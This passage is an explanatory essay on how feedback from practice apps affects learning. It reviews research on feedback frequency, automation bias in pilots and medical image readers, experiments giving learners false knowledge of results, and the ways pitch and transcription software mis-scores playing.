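Failing to find harm does not show that there is none. If each experiment has less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a small effect, most will miss it even if it is real. McKay and colleagues conclude only that robust evidence is lacking. In both reviews that give a figure for delayed tests, the estimate slightly favours less feedback.

A supporter of the guidance hypothesis can add that these reviews mostly cover a different kind of feedback from the live display in a practice app. McKay and colleagues examined terminal feedback, and in many of the pooled experiments people practised small laboratory movements for an hour or less. A practice app may show a live pitch line every day for months. In the experiment with two dials, live feedback left people much less accurate than feedback after each attempt. Both groups got feedback on every attempt,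 so a review of how often people receive terminal feedback could not have detected this effect.

This is a good reply to anyone who cites the reviews as evidence that live displays are safe. But it does not support the general rule that frequent feedback harms learning, which textbooks have long taught based on these same experiments. The rule's supporters also cannot blame the simplicity of the tasks, because Marschall and colleagues found the clearest signs of harm in simple laboratory tasks.

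Live feedback does not always do harm either. Fujii's tone and the Belfast melody were live, and neither left people worse off than those who had practised with less feedback. The balance experiment by Marco-Ahulló and colleagues is weak evidence the other way, because only the people who saw the live display on two attempts out of three improved. The harm probably depends on whether the display replaces something learners will need later, as the moving dot did. A pitch line might replace listening for a violinist who corrects her pitch by watching the screen, but she can still hear every note she plays.

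The weak evidence also counts against the claim that beginners need constant feedback. If the frequency of feedback makes little difference, beginners may do just as well with less, and Marschall and colleagues conclude that teachers need not comment on every attempt. Fujii's experiment suggests otherwise, but it had only twenty participants, so the doubts about small experiments apply to it too.

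## The case that uncritical acceptance is the greater danger

The arguments about how often to give feedback are based on the assumption that a note marked red was out of tune. Suppose instead that the violinist's app marks one note in ten incorrectly. Seeing the colours less often would spare her some false corrections, but it wouldn't help her recognise the ones she still got.

On this view, dependence on an accurate app is the lesser problem, because the learner discovers it the first time she has to play without the app. But if the app marks a wrong pitch as correct and she trusts it, she may practise that pitch for weeks without noticing the mistake.

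The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses automation bias among the risks to human autonomy, separately from malfunctions of AI systems. This makes sense, since people can stop checking a tool that works well most of the time. But nearly all the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and students in simulators, and very little from people learning a physical skill.

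### False alarms in the cockpit

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the pilots followed this advice, although other instruments contradicted it. Only 25 per cent of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

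In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term as errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case something like "if there were a problem, the computer would have warned me".

These errors take two forms. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a dancer takes the lack of a correction from SkeletonDance as proof of being in time. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A violinist does this when she moves her finger off an in-tune A because the note turned red.

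The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have justified shutting it down.

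Some pilots explained this by saying they remembered other signs of fire, which the simulator had not shown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". If something similar happens in music, a violinist may begin to hear an in-tune A as sharp once the app marks it red, and sincerely believe that she hears the error herself.

The pilots also missed 55 per cent of the events that the automation failed to report. Every pilot had the automation, so it is unknown how many they would have missed without it. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) quote the 55 per cent figure in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* but credit it to a later experiment with students.

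Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not. Each of the 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. For half of the students, a computer also announced when a gauge or the map required a response. The experimenters told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

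Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, gives enough detail to work out where the computer helped and where it hurt.

| Average number of correct responses | With computer | Without computer |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the computer announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

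Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while the others missed 3 per cent of the same events. They also obeyed 65 per cent of the false instructions, and almost a quarter of them obeyed all six. (The students without the computer never received a false instruction, so they could not make this mistake.)

In the 1999 paper, students who had the computer did better over all 100 events than students who did not. The abstract states that the students without it did better, but that is true only of the events on which the computer failed. Having the computer raised students' success rate by about 13 percentage points where it was right and lowered it by about 51 where it was wrong. If the computer had failed on more than about one event in five and students had relied on it just as heavily, they would have done better without it.

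### Are beginners more exposed?

The best-known comparison of novices and experts is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each image came with a suggested rating that they had chosen themselves but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

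| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with true suggestions | Correct ratings with false suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced readers were misled less often, but even the very experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was false. These figures are weak evidence about daily practice, because the supposed AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

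More recent studies have used real software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan both with and without a commercial AI program, which had raised a false alarm on half of the scans.

The program flagged some places where there was no aneurysm. When the three least experienced readers worked alone, 63 per cent of their ratings of these places said they were certain there was no aneurysm. With the program, that share fell to 23 per cent, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans for these places 21 times instead of 9. For the three most experienced readers, the share was 63 per cent with or without the program.

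But the beginners also had the most to gain. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the program, while the more experienced readers found nearly all of them without help. Each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could account for much of the difference between the groups.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers with a much worse program. It had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays from a real hospital. Its feedback made people more accurate, except when the feedback was wrong and, among the students, when the X-rays showed an abnormality. Both groups said they trusted the program less by the end, even though nobody had told them the right answers. People can apparently notice that a tool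 is poor without such help, although this one was hardly better than chance.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 per cent of the time they went from a good first estimate to a worse one when the AI was wrong. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

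Pilots are an exception. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in the 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Mosier suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. The effect of experience may depend on what people learn from it. Radiologists learn what an aneurysm looks like from years of reading scans, but pilots who work with a reliable computer for years may mainly learn that it is reliable. A musician who has used the same app for a long time could have learned to recognize mistakes by ear, or mainly that the app is usually right.

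All the medical studies tested how people judge images, not how they perform a movement. A violinist has felt her finger land and heard the note, so she has more evidence to set against a false red. But she has to judge the note while playing, and the pathologists relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. Experiments that give people false feedback about their own movements, and trials of AI tutors for surgeons, are closer to her situation.

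### Why people follow a tool that is wrong

One proposed cause of uncritical acceptance is a program's good early record. Researchers deliberately created such a record in two of these studies. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first false one, and Kim's readers saw five sample cases in which the program had found a real aneurysm. An app that marks a beginner's first easy scales correctly could lead her to trust it in the same way.

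Yet people also follow tools they don't trust very much. The students in Skitka's study thought about 82 per cent of the computer's instructions were right, when 94 per cent were, and still followed most of the wrong ones. However, those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors.

Saving effort is another likely cause, especially of omission errors. If a computer monitors the gauges, people may check them less, much as they slack off when they share a job with a colleague. Students who felt that the computer had become responsible for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers spent 28 per cent less time on each scan with the program.

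But the students with the computer reported working just as hard as the others and followed the moving target no better, so any attention they took off the gauges did not improve the rest of their flying.

Low confidence also contributes to uncritical acceptance. Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, not that the computer is wrong. Beginners are in that position most of the time. A violinist who started three weeks ago has good reason to suspect her own ear when a note that sounded fine turns red.

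Displays may make uncritical acceptance more likely. Mosier argues that cockpit designers have favoured pictures and colours that encourage a quick, intuitive response, even though pilots need to check whether several readings agree. One of her examples is a collision warning that shows pilots how to steer from a red zone into a green one. A practice app's red and green notes likewise prompt a correction without encouraging the player to ask whether it is right.

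Warnings only partly protect people from following false instructions. In a further experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. Students told only that they could check the computer's instructions followed an average of 3.8 of the six false ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.3, which was not significantly fewer. Only a full explanation of omission and commission errors clearly lowered the average, to 2.6. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, and adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

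Some uncritical acceptance has little to do with automation. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. Music pupils presumably follow teachers' false corrections too, though an app is present for far more of their practice.

### When following the tool is sensible

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and encourages people to treat training as the remedy. "Automation bias" has a similar problem, because it makes following a machine sound irrational. Philosophers sometimes use "bias" more neutrally, for any assumption that helps people decide when the evidence leaves a question open. In the more critical sense, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of good judgement. Whether a beginner who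 trusts her app is biased in that sense depends on how good her own judgement is.

Suppose she can tell by ear whether a note is in tune 60 per cent of the time, and the app is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in two situations:

app right, ear wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

app wrong, ear right: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The beginner and the app disagree on 42 notes in every 100, and the app is right on 36 of those. She should therefore follow the app when they disagree, because it will be right six times out of seven. A professional who judges 95 per cent of notes correctly should trust their own ear instead, because the app will be right in only about a third of their disagreements.

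An experiment that counts how often people follow a false suggestion will therefore find more "automation bias" in beginners even if everyone behaves sensibly. In the mammogram experiment, for example, 28 of the 40 test images came with true suggestions and 12 with false ones. The inexperienced readers' scores work out at about 62 per cent correct, but they would have scored 70 per cent by copying every suggestion. They followed many false suggestions, but they also lost marks by rejecting true ones. The very experienced readers scored about 71 per cent, roughly what copying would have given them.

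The pathology study raises the same doubt in a different form. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a violinist thinks her note is 10 cents sharp, reads 30 on the screen and settles on 20, she has moved 10 of the 20 cents between her estimate and the reading, which gives the reading a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for almost as much as the pathologist's own. They call this pull towards the AI's number anchoring. But they also report that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 0.5. Most people give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

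Skitka's students are harder to excuse because they knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the computer could be wrong. Weighing the reliability of the sources could not justify following the computer when it contradicted the gauges. Skitka also asked whether automation bias really is a bias. She proposed a strict test in which people would know exactly how reliable both sources were and could see both equally easily. The test would show whether they still chose the automated source when it was the less reliable one.

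Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias from strong. In the weak form, people follow the tool without checking contrary evidence that was easily available. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the tool anyway. If the app marks the violinist's perfect A red and she moves her finger without playing the open A string to compare, her bias is weak. If she plays the open string, hears that the notes match and still moves her finger, it is strong. If she has no contrary evidence within reach, she shows no automation bias, even though the app has misled her.

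Some writers who consider uncritical acceptance the greater danger regard weak bias as a kind of negligence, and strong bias as giving the machine unearned authority. They are thinking mainly of professionals whose decisions have serious consequences, and who have a duty to use their own judgement. A beginner practising scales has no such duty. If her untrained ear is the only evidence against the app's feedback, she can be aware of the conflict and still be right to follow the app.

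The calculation changes when she can compare her note with an open string. Suppose the comparison gives her the right answer 98 per cent of the time. When it disagrees with the app, it will be right more than five times as often as the app, so ignoring it would be a mistake. Her ear may also be more reliable on some notes than on others. If she is right 60 per cent of the time overall but 95 per cent of the time when she feels sure, she should trust her ear on the notes she feels sure about, as the professional does. She is wrong to defer to the app when she has better evidence and doesn't look at it or use it. Checking every note would be tedious, but checking one that sounded right and was marked red takes a few seconds.

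### What sensible deference can cost a learner

These calculations concern only whether she judges today's notes correctly. A radiologist's patient needs the right answer now, but a violinist practising alone loses very little if she misjudges a note. One purpose of her practice is to improve her ear, which is right only 60 per cent of the time.

The guidance hypothesis already gives the learner a reason to judge each note before she sees the app's colour. This doesn't make her less accurate, because she can still accept the app's answer. If she waits for the colour, she will be right just as often, about nine notes in ten, but without testing her ear.

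A beginner has good reason to defer to an app that judges pitch better than she does. But if deferring keeps her from training her ear, she will have just as much reason to defer next year, and she may be no better at catching the app's mistakes. Random mistakes each do little damage, but if the app always misjudges a certain note, she will practise the wrong pitch until it feels right.

Two studies suggest that people can do better with a tool while their own ability suffers, although neither involved a tool misjudging a movement. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a study from the Wharton business school in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who never used it, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. This may be more because they skipped the work than because they believed wrong answers.

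The other study, which Sánchez describes, involved 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, people who already had the skill became worse at noticing growths for themselves within months.

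## Whether learners follow a wrong correction against their own senses

If an app always reads a note too high, or always too low, a violinist who trusts it over her own ear can learn the wrong pitch. Mart Buekers, Richard Magill and their colleagues spent much of the 1990s testing whether people trust false feedback over their own senses. They gave learners false knowledge of results (KR) on a task in which the learners could see their own errors, then measured whether they followed the KR or what they saw.

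### A task that needs no feedback

The task is a little like hitting a moving ball. The textbook *Motor Learning and Control* (Magill and Anderson, 2016) describes a track 281 centimetres long with a row of small lights that come on one after another, so that a light seems to run along it. The learner uses a bat to try to knock down a small wooden barrier under one of the lights just as that light comes on. The error is how early or late the learner knocks down the barrier, in milliseconds.

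Learners can watch the bat and the light, so they should be able to do without knowledge of results (KR). Magill, Chamberlin and Hall (1991), in *Verbal knowledge of results as redundant information*, tested this in four experiments. People made 75 practice attempts, and the groups differed in how many came with a spoken report of the error. The light ran at one speed in two experiments and at three speeds in random order in the other two. The groups did equally well on later tests without KR, at both practised and new speeds, and kept their skill for a day regardless of how many reports they had heard.

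If KR adds nothing on this task, false KR ought to be harmless. A learner could look at the lights and disregard it.

### Following the screen

Buekers, Magill and Hall tested this in 1992, in an experiment that Magill and Anderson describe. After each attempt, a computer monitor showed three of the four groups of learners a figure for how early or late they had been. The first group always saw its true error. The second always saw a figure 100 milliseconds later than the truth, so a learner who hit the barrier exactly on time was told she was 100 milliseconds late. The third saw true figures for 50 attempts and then, without explanation, false ones for 25. The fourth group saw no figures.

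The people who saw no figures did as well as those who saw true ones, which agrees with the 1991 result. But the people who saw false figures learned to match them and swung too early. The group that switched after 50 attempts soon did the same, even though it had already been learning the task correctly. Everyone then took tests without KR straight after practice, a day later and a week later. The false figures still affected performance on all three tests, so these learners would have done better with no figures at all.

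This harm differs from feedback dependence. Buekers's learners were wrong during the feedback and remained so after it was removed, and nothing in their practice could have alerted them, because the figures on the monitor were improving.

In *The Effects of Erroneous Knowledge of Results on Transfer of Anticipation Timing*, McNevin and colleagues (1994) asked whether people had only memorised one wrong moment for a light moving at one speed. They repeated the training, again adding a false 100 milliseconds to the KR, and a day later tested people without KR on 15 attempts at each of two new speeds. Those who had seen only false figures were biased at the new speeds too. Those who had seen 50 true figures before 25 false ones showed a bias in the same direction, but it was not significant.

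The false figures also changed how people moved. Van Loon, Buekers and colleagues (1998) recorded the movements of 40 people on a similar task that required a two-part arm movement. Some of them saw true figures for 100 attempts and false ones for the next 50. After the switch, they changed the timing of the part in which the arm extends. They also made smaller movements, which might have got them to the target sooner, but so did all the other groups, including the one that saw no figures.

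Participants may have trusted the number on the monitor because they had no reason to expect false information in a university laboratory. They may also have thought their task was to get the number to zero, whatever the lights did. These reasons could explain what they did during practice, but they less convincingly explain what they did a week later, when no number was shown.

### How a constant error settles in

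The learner gets no warning that the tool is wrong. Suppose, for example, that it always adds 200 milliseconds to the true error. A learner who swings exactly on time sees "200 late", so she swings 200 milliseconds sooner. She is now 200 milliseconds early, but the tool reads zero. If she drifts back towards the right moment, the displayed error grows, and she seems to be getting worse.

In symbols, let e be her true error, with early errors negative. The tool shows e + 200. If she corrects by the whole of what she reads, her next error is

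e − (e + 200) = −200

wherever she started. Correcting more cautiously doesn't help her much. If she corrects by half of what she reads, and starts exactly on time, her errors run 0, −100, −150, −175 and so on, and she ends up in the same place after a few more attempts.

She does better if she gives some weight to her own eyes. Suppose she averages the error she sees, e milliseconds, with the error the tool shows, e + 200. She then believes her error is e + 100, so she stops correcting when she is 100 milliseconds early. More generally, if she gives the tool's figure a weight of w, she settles 200 × w milliseconds early, which ranges from 0 if she ignores the tool (w = 0) to 200 if she ignores her eyes (w = 1).

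A 2002 experiment compared feedback that was always wrong in the same direction with feedback that was wrong in both directions. Thirty-two volunteers practised the light task 31 times. One group saw true figures, one saw figures that were always 200 milliseconds too late, one saw figures that were always 200 milliseconds too early, and one saw an equal mixture of the two false kinds. All of them then made 31 attempts without KR straight away and another 31 the next day. The two groups with a constant error in their feedback made larger errors than the group with true KR, but the group with the mixture did not.

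These people may have noticed that the figures made no sense and stopped reading them, or they may have been protected without noticing, because they changed their timing only slightly after each attempt. The group clearly didn't correct by the whole of each figure, which would have put them 200 milliseconds off on every attempt, sometimes early and sometimes late. With the random mixture, a learner who corrects by only a tenth of each figure would typically be about 45 milliseconds off (ignoring the ordinary variation in her swing), because most of the corrections cancel. With a constant error in the figures, the same learner would drift to about 190 milliseconds early by the end of 31 attempts.

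Each group had only eight people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. This makes the apparent harmlessness of mixed false feedback less certain than the harm from constant false feedback, which was large enough to show up anyway.

### True feedback in between, or none

Real tools are right some of the time, so Buekers, Magill and Sneyers (1994) alternated false KR with true KR. They found that learners ignored the false figures. It seems likely that the learners noticed the figures conflicting and went back to judging by the lights. Slow correction alone probably does not explain the result. If the false figures all erred in the same direction, as in the 1992 study, averaging them with the true ones would have left learners with half the bias.

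The result changed when the researchers gave no KR on the attempts that had previously received true figures. False figures still misled learners when they came on every second attempt or on one attempt in five, but not when nine attempts without KR separated one false figure from the next.

Ben, in the invented example at the start, sees his errors only after every fifth run-through, as the guidance hypothesis would advise, and this should keep him from depending on his app. But if the app is always wrong in the same direction, he is in much the same position as the people who saw a false figure on one attempt in five. Judging four run-throughs by ear may not be enough to make him doubt the app's feedback on the fifth.

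The experiment doesn't show why a false figure after only one attempt in ten was harmless. The nine attempts between false figures may have given people time to form their own judgment and trust it over a false figure. Or they may have seen too few false figures to drift far, in which case longer practice might have misled them too.

### Long practice and a warning

Beginners might follow false KR only because they lack experience. Buekers and Magill (1995), in *The Role of Task Experience and Prior Knowledge*, gave people 450 attempts at the light task, six times as many as in the 1992 study. For the first 400 attempts, half of them had true KR and half had none. The researchers then switched half of each group to false KR without telling them.

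By then these people had a lot of experience comparing a bat with a light, but the false figures still misled them. This happened both to those who had practised with KR and to those who had practised without it, during the last 50 attempts and on a test one minute later.

A week later, the people who had first made 400 attempts with true KR had recovered, but those who had first made 400 attempts with no KR still showed the bias.

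The guidance hypothesis would predict the opposite, because the people without KR had relied on their eyes for 400 attempts. But they had never been able to check whether they were reading the lights correctly, and the first figures they saw were false. The others had compared what they saw with a true figure 400 times, which may have taught them how far to trust their eyes. If so, accurate feedback can strengthen a learner's own judgement, and withholding it leaves her more likely to be misled by a faulty tool later. The evidence is thin, because detecting a bias in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

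In a further experiment, Buekers and Magill warned people beforehand that the KR might be false. On the later tests without KR, the warning had helped only those who had alternated between attempts with false KR and attempts with none. People who had seen false KR on every attempt were misled despite the warning.

Alternating false figures with attempts without KR did not protect people enough in 1994, and a warning alone was not enough in 1995, but the two together worked. This may be because a warning gives people a motive to check the tool, but they also need some attempts on which they can look at the lights without being given a figure. Skitka's students, who flew simulated flights with a fallible computer, also got little protection from being told that they could check it.

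### Why people doubt what they see

Buekers and Magill argue that these results occur because people follow false feedback when they are unsure of what they perceive, and that experience or advance knowledge can reduce this uncertainty. Magill and Anderson add that the sight of the bat and the light may be hard to observe consciously, interpret and use, though they note that people can learn from this kind of visual information without being aware of it.

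This would explain why learners in the experiments followed the number on a monitor over what they saw, even though they could learn the task by sight with no KR at all. A person may adjust her swing from what she sees and still be unable to say that she was 20 milliseconds early. When the monitor shows "80 late", she has no figure of her own to compare with it.

Researchers disagree about how much people know of their own timing errors. According to *Awareness of both global uncertainty and feedback in human time estimation*, some experiments found that people could report both the size and the direction of an error, while others found that people knew only that they had made one. If learners know only that they made an error, a false correction would be very hard to resist. When a learner senses a mistake and then reads "late", the feedback would seem to supply the direction they couldn't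 sense themselves.

She may also stop sensing that anything is wrong. Ryan and Fritz (2007), in *Erroneous Knowledge of Results Affects Decision and Memory Processes on Timing Tasks*, gave people false feedback about how well they had timed an interval in their heads. Their timing became inaccurate, but they judged it to be accurate. The shift was proportional to the size of the error in the feedback, as expected from the arithmetic above if people give the tool a constant weight.

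Ryan and Fritz traced the shift to different causes in two versions of the task. When people had to produce an interval, the false KR changed their memory of how long it was. When they had to reproduce one, it changed when they decided to respond. If both can happen in music, one violinist might come to remember the wrong pitch as the right one, while another might remember the right pitch but get used to putting her finger in the wrong place. The first violinist would presumably find it harder to hear the mistake.

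However, someone who times an interval in her head has no light to look at and little else to check the KR against, so it is reasonable for her to believe it. These results are therefore better evidence about how false feedback works than about automation bias.

*Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* offers a somewhat different account, based on visual judgements about whether two lines are aligned. It suggests that people given false feedback start trying to get good feedback instead of trying to do the task, and return to the task once the feedback stops. People's accuracy recovered without any true feedback in an experiment where the difference between the possible answers was clear, but not in another where the difference was fuzzy.

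That pattern also fits the uncertainty account, since people recovered only where they could tell the answers apart themselves. It suggests roughly when a musician might resist a wrong correction. Pitch is easy to judge when an A is played against the open A string, but harder to judge on a passing note in a fast scale.

The uncertainty account is too easy to apply after the fact, because researchers can infer how certain people were from whether false feedback misled them. A better test would be to measure, before the false feedback starts, how well each learner can judge her own errors, and then use that to predict who will follow it.

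### Footballers and trombonists

The light task takes a fraction of a second, and most people have never done it before. Ford, Hodges and Williams (2007), whose experiment Magill and Anderson also describe, instead tested 20 expert footballers. The players kicked a ball over a barrier towards a target on the ground, and could not see its flight after it left the foot. They then watched a video of the kick. For half of them, the video showed the ball landing in the right place but peaking about 75 centimetres lower than it really had. These players began to kick higher than those who saw a true video.

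The result shows that years of skilled kicking had not made the feel of a kick reliable enough for the players to trust it over a video. Magill and Anderson take the result to mean that the players trusted the video over their own senses. This is true only of the senses they had left, because the experimenters had prevented them from watching the ball, which is the obvious way to judge its height.

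In music, there seems to be just one experiment of this kind. Schlegel and Springer (2018), in *Effects of Accurate and Inaccurate Visual Feedback On the Tuning Accuracy*, asked 29 high school and 30 college trombonists to match a recorded G played through headphones. Each made three attempts, with a different electronic tuner each time. One tuner was accurate. The researchers had set the other two wrong, one to treat 437 hertz as the A that should be 440 and the other to treat 443 that way. This works out to about 12 cents flat and 12 cents sharp, a small error but visible on a tuner's display.

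The players were significantly less accurate with the sharp tuner than with either of the others. The flat tuner did not have this effect. College players were more accurate than high school players with every tuner. The players' confidence had little to do with how well in tune they played.

It is unclear why only the sharp tuner did harm. If the players already tended to play a little sharp, following the flat tuner would have brought them closer to the recorded note, and following the sharp one would have taken them further from it. In that case, they may have followed both tuners to some extent. Or they may have ignored the flat tuner because a flat note sounded worse to them.

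The trombonists could hear the correct note, so they had better evidence against the tuner than Buekers's learners had against the monitor, yet a false tuner still made some difference. But they were not beginners, and with one attempt per tuner they had no time to learn a wrong pitch or to find out that a tuner was wrong. No published experiment appears to have given beginners on an instrument false automated corrections over days or weeks of practice and then tested them without the tool. The best evidence about such beginners still comes from Buekers's task with a row of lights and a wooden barrier.

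## Where automated corrections of playing and movement go wrong

Researchers chose how wrong the figures would be in the false-feedback experiments, but a practice app's errors come from its microphone or camera, its software and the rules its designers chose. Some errors are random, as when a slammed door makes the app mark a correct note as wrong. Errors that are always in the same direction matter more, because learners in the light task drifted towards a constant error but seemed to cope with a random mixture.

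### A tuner that is always wrong about thirds

Suppose the violinist plays a C sharp together with her open A string, which sounds at 440 Hz. The two notes blend most smoothly when their frequencies are in the ratio 5 to 4, which puts the C sharp at 550 Hz. Musicians call this a pure major third. In cents it measures

1200 × log2(5/4) ≈ 386

A piano's major third is wider than a pure one because pianos use equal temperament, which divides the octave into twelve equal semitones. The major third is therefore exactly 400 cents, which puts the C sharp above a 440 Hz A at 554.4 Hz. A standard tuner uses the same temperament, so it always shows a pure third as about 14 cents flat.

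She may be able to hear that the tuner's reading is misleading. Every note contains fainter tones at multiples of its frequency. If the C sharp is at 550 Hz, its fourth multiple matches the fifth multiple of the A, at 2,200 Hz. If the C sharp is at 554.4 Hz, those two tones are about 17 Hz apart, which makes the sound rougher.

With a tolerance of 20 cents, a pure third shows green, but a player can go 34 cents above it before the note turns red and only 6 cents below it. With a tolerance of 12 cents, a pure third is always red. *Distorted Sounds* (2025), on the physics of modern music, lists larger gaps between pure and equal-tempered intervals, including nearly 16 cents for a major sixth and 31 for the minor seventh that barbershop singers use.

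But 386 cents isn't always right. If a piano is playing the same C sharp, she has to match the piano. In a melody, skilled musicians often follow neither system. *Deep Autotuner* (2019), a paper on correcting karaoke singing, cites studies in which professionals often performed sharp of their accompaniment and tended to make rising intervals large and falling ones small. Any of these targets would help a beginner who misses notes by 40 cents, so the tuner's fixed grid starts to mislead her when she is nearly in tune.

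Fixed tolerances can also cause an app to mark expressive playing as wrong. Suppose a player's vibrato swings smoothly 30 cents either side of a perfect A. With a tolerance of 20 cents, the pitch is out of range more than half the time. An app could average the pitch over the whole note, but then it would also accept a beginner's unsteady wobble.

Timing raises the same difficulty. Tests of note-detection software, such as those in *TART* (2026), a paper on transcribing guitar recordings, often count a note as correct if it starts within 50 milliseconds of the true time. If an app judged learners by that window, it would mark a pianist wrong for stretching a quaver by a fifth at the end of a phrase. At 100 beats a minute a quaver lasts 300 milliseconds, so the next note would start 60 milliseconds late.

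### Mishearing the notes

A pitch detector such as YIN can mistake the A at 440 Hz for the A an octave below, because a sound wave that repeats every 2.27 milliseconds also matches itself after 4.55 milliseconds. An app can avoid these false corrections by ignoring octaves, but then it will miss a learner who is in the wrong octave. *SwiftF0* (2025), which describes a newer detector, points out that one common accuracy measure doesn't penalise octave errors.

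Published accuracy figures for pitch detectors can be misleading. *Computational Extraction of Intonation and Tuning Systems* (2025) cites scores of about 91 per cent for two leading detectors on recorded singing. But under the usual measure, which *PESTO* (2025) explains, a reading is correct if it is within 50 cents of the true pitch. A reading that is 40 cents off counts as correct, even though an app might allow the learner an error of only 20 cents. Another detector, Basic Pitch, has a resolution of three steps per semitone, according to *PitchBench* (2026). If it rounds to the nearest step, the rounding alone can put a reading off by nearly 17 cents.

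Researchers usually measure note detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of reported notes that are real with the share of real notes that the program reports. Solo piano is the easiest case. The program in *A Distribution Matching Approach to Neural Piano Transcription with Optimal Transport* (2026) scores 98.4 per cent for finding when notes start. Its score falls to 90.8 per cent when the program must also find when they end, perhaps because the pedal keeps notes sounding after the finger has left the key.

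Music transcription programs make more mistakes on unfamiliar recordings. In *Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models*, Marták et al. (2025) found that the scores of leading piano transcription programs fell by about 20 points when the sound of the recording changed and by about another 14 when the genre changed, although the programs remained fairly good at finding where notes start. *Harmonica* (2026) reports that one well-known program scored only 29 per cent on distorted electric guitar.

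Chords are difficult because their notes share many of their higher tones, which can make a missing note hard to detect. *LadderSym* (Chou, Jajal and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that compares a recording with the score and reports missed and extra notes. On competition pieces full of dense chords, with mistakes added artificially, the program scored about 55 per cent for missed notes. It scored higher on 20 simpler pieces played by three novice pianists, at 78.5 per cent for missed notes and 81.6 per cent for extra ones. The novices' figures are the most relevant to beginners, but they come from only three people and a research program, not a commercial app.

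False corrections also become a larger share of the total as a learner improves. Suppose an app flags 80 per cent of wrong notes but also flags 5 per cent of correct ones. A beginner who plays 70 notes in 100 correctly gets about 24 valid corrections and 3 or 4 false ones. Once she plays 95 correctly, she gets 4 valid corrections and about 5 false ones. More than half of the corrections are now false, but she has spent months learning that the app's corrections are nearly always right.

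### Losing the place or the beat

Score-following software can also lose track of the player's place. *RUMAA* (Chang, Dixon and Benetos, 2025) tested established methods of matching piano performances to scores. With every repeat written out in full, the methods scored about 97 to 99 per cent. On two pieces with ordinary repeat signs, which the methods couldn't interpret, they scored between 13 and 36 per cent. The researchers' own program scored 98.4 per cent in both cases. A beginner who stumbles and starts the bar again could cause similar trouble, because the score doesn't show that repeat.

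Missed and added notes can also disrupt the matching. In *Detecting Music Performance Errors with Transformers* (2025), an older method lost its alignment after such mistakes and labelled correct notes as extra, so one real mistake can lead to several false corrections. The newer program that Chou and colleagues tested doesn't depend on this kind of matching, but they did not design it for playing at, say, half speed, which is how many people practise a new piece.

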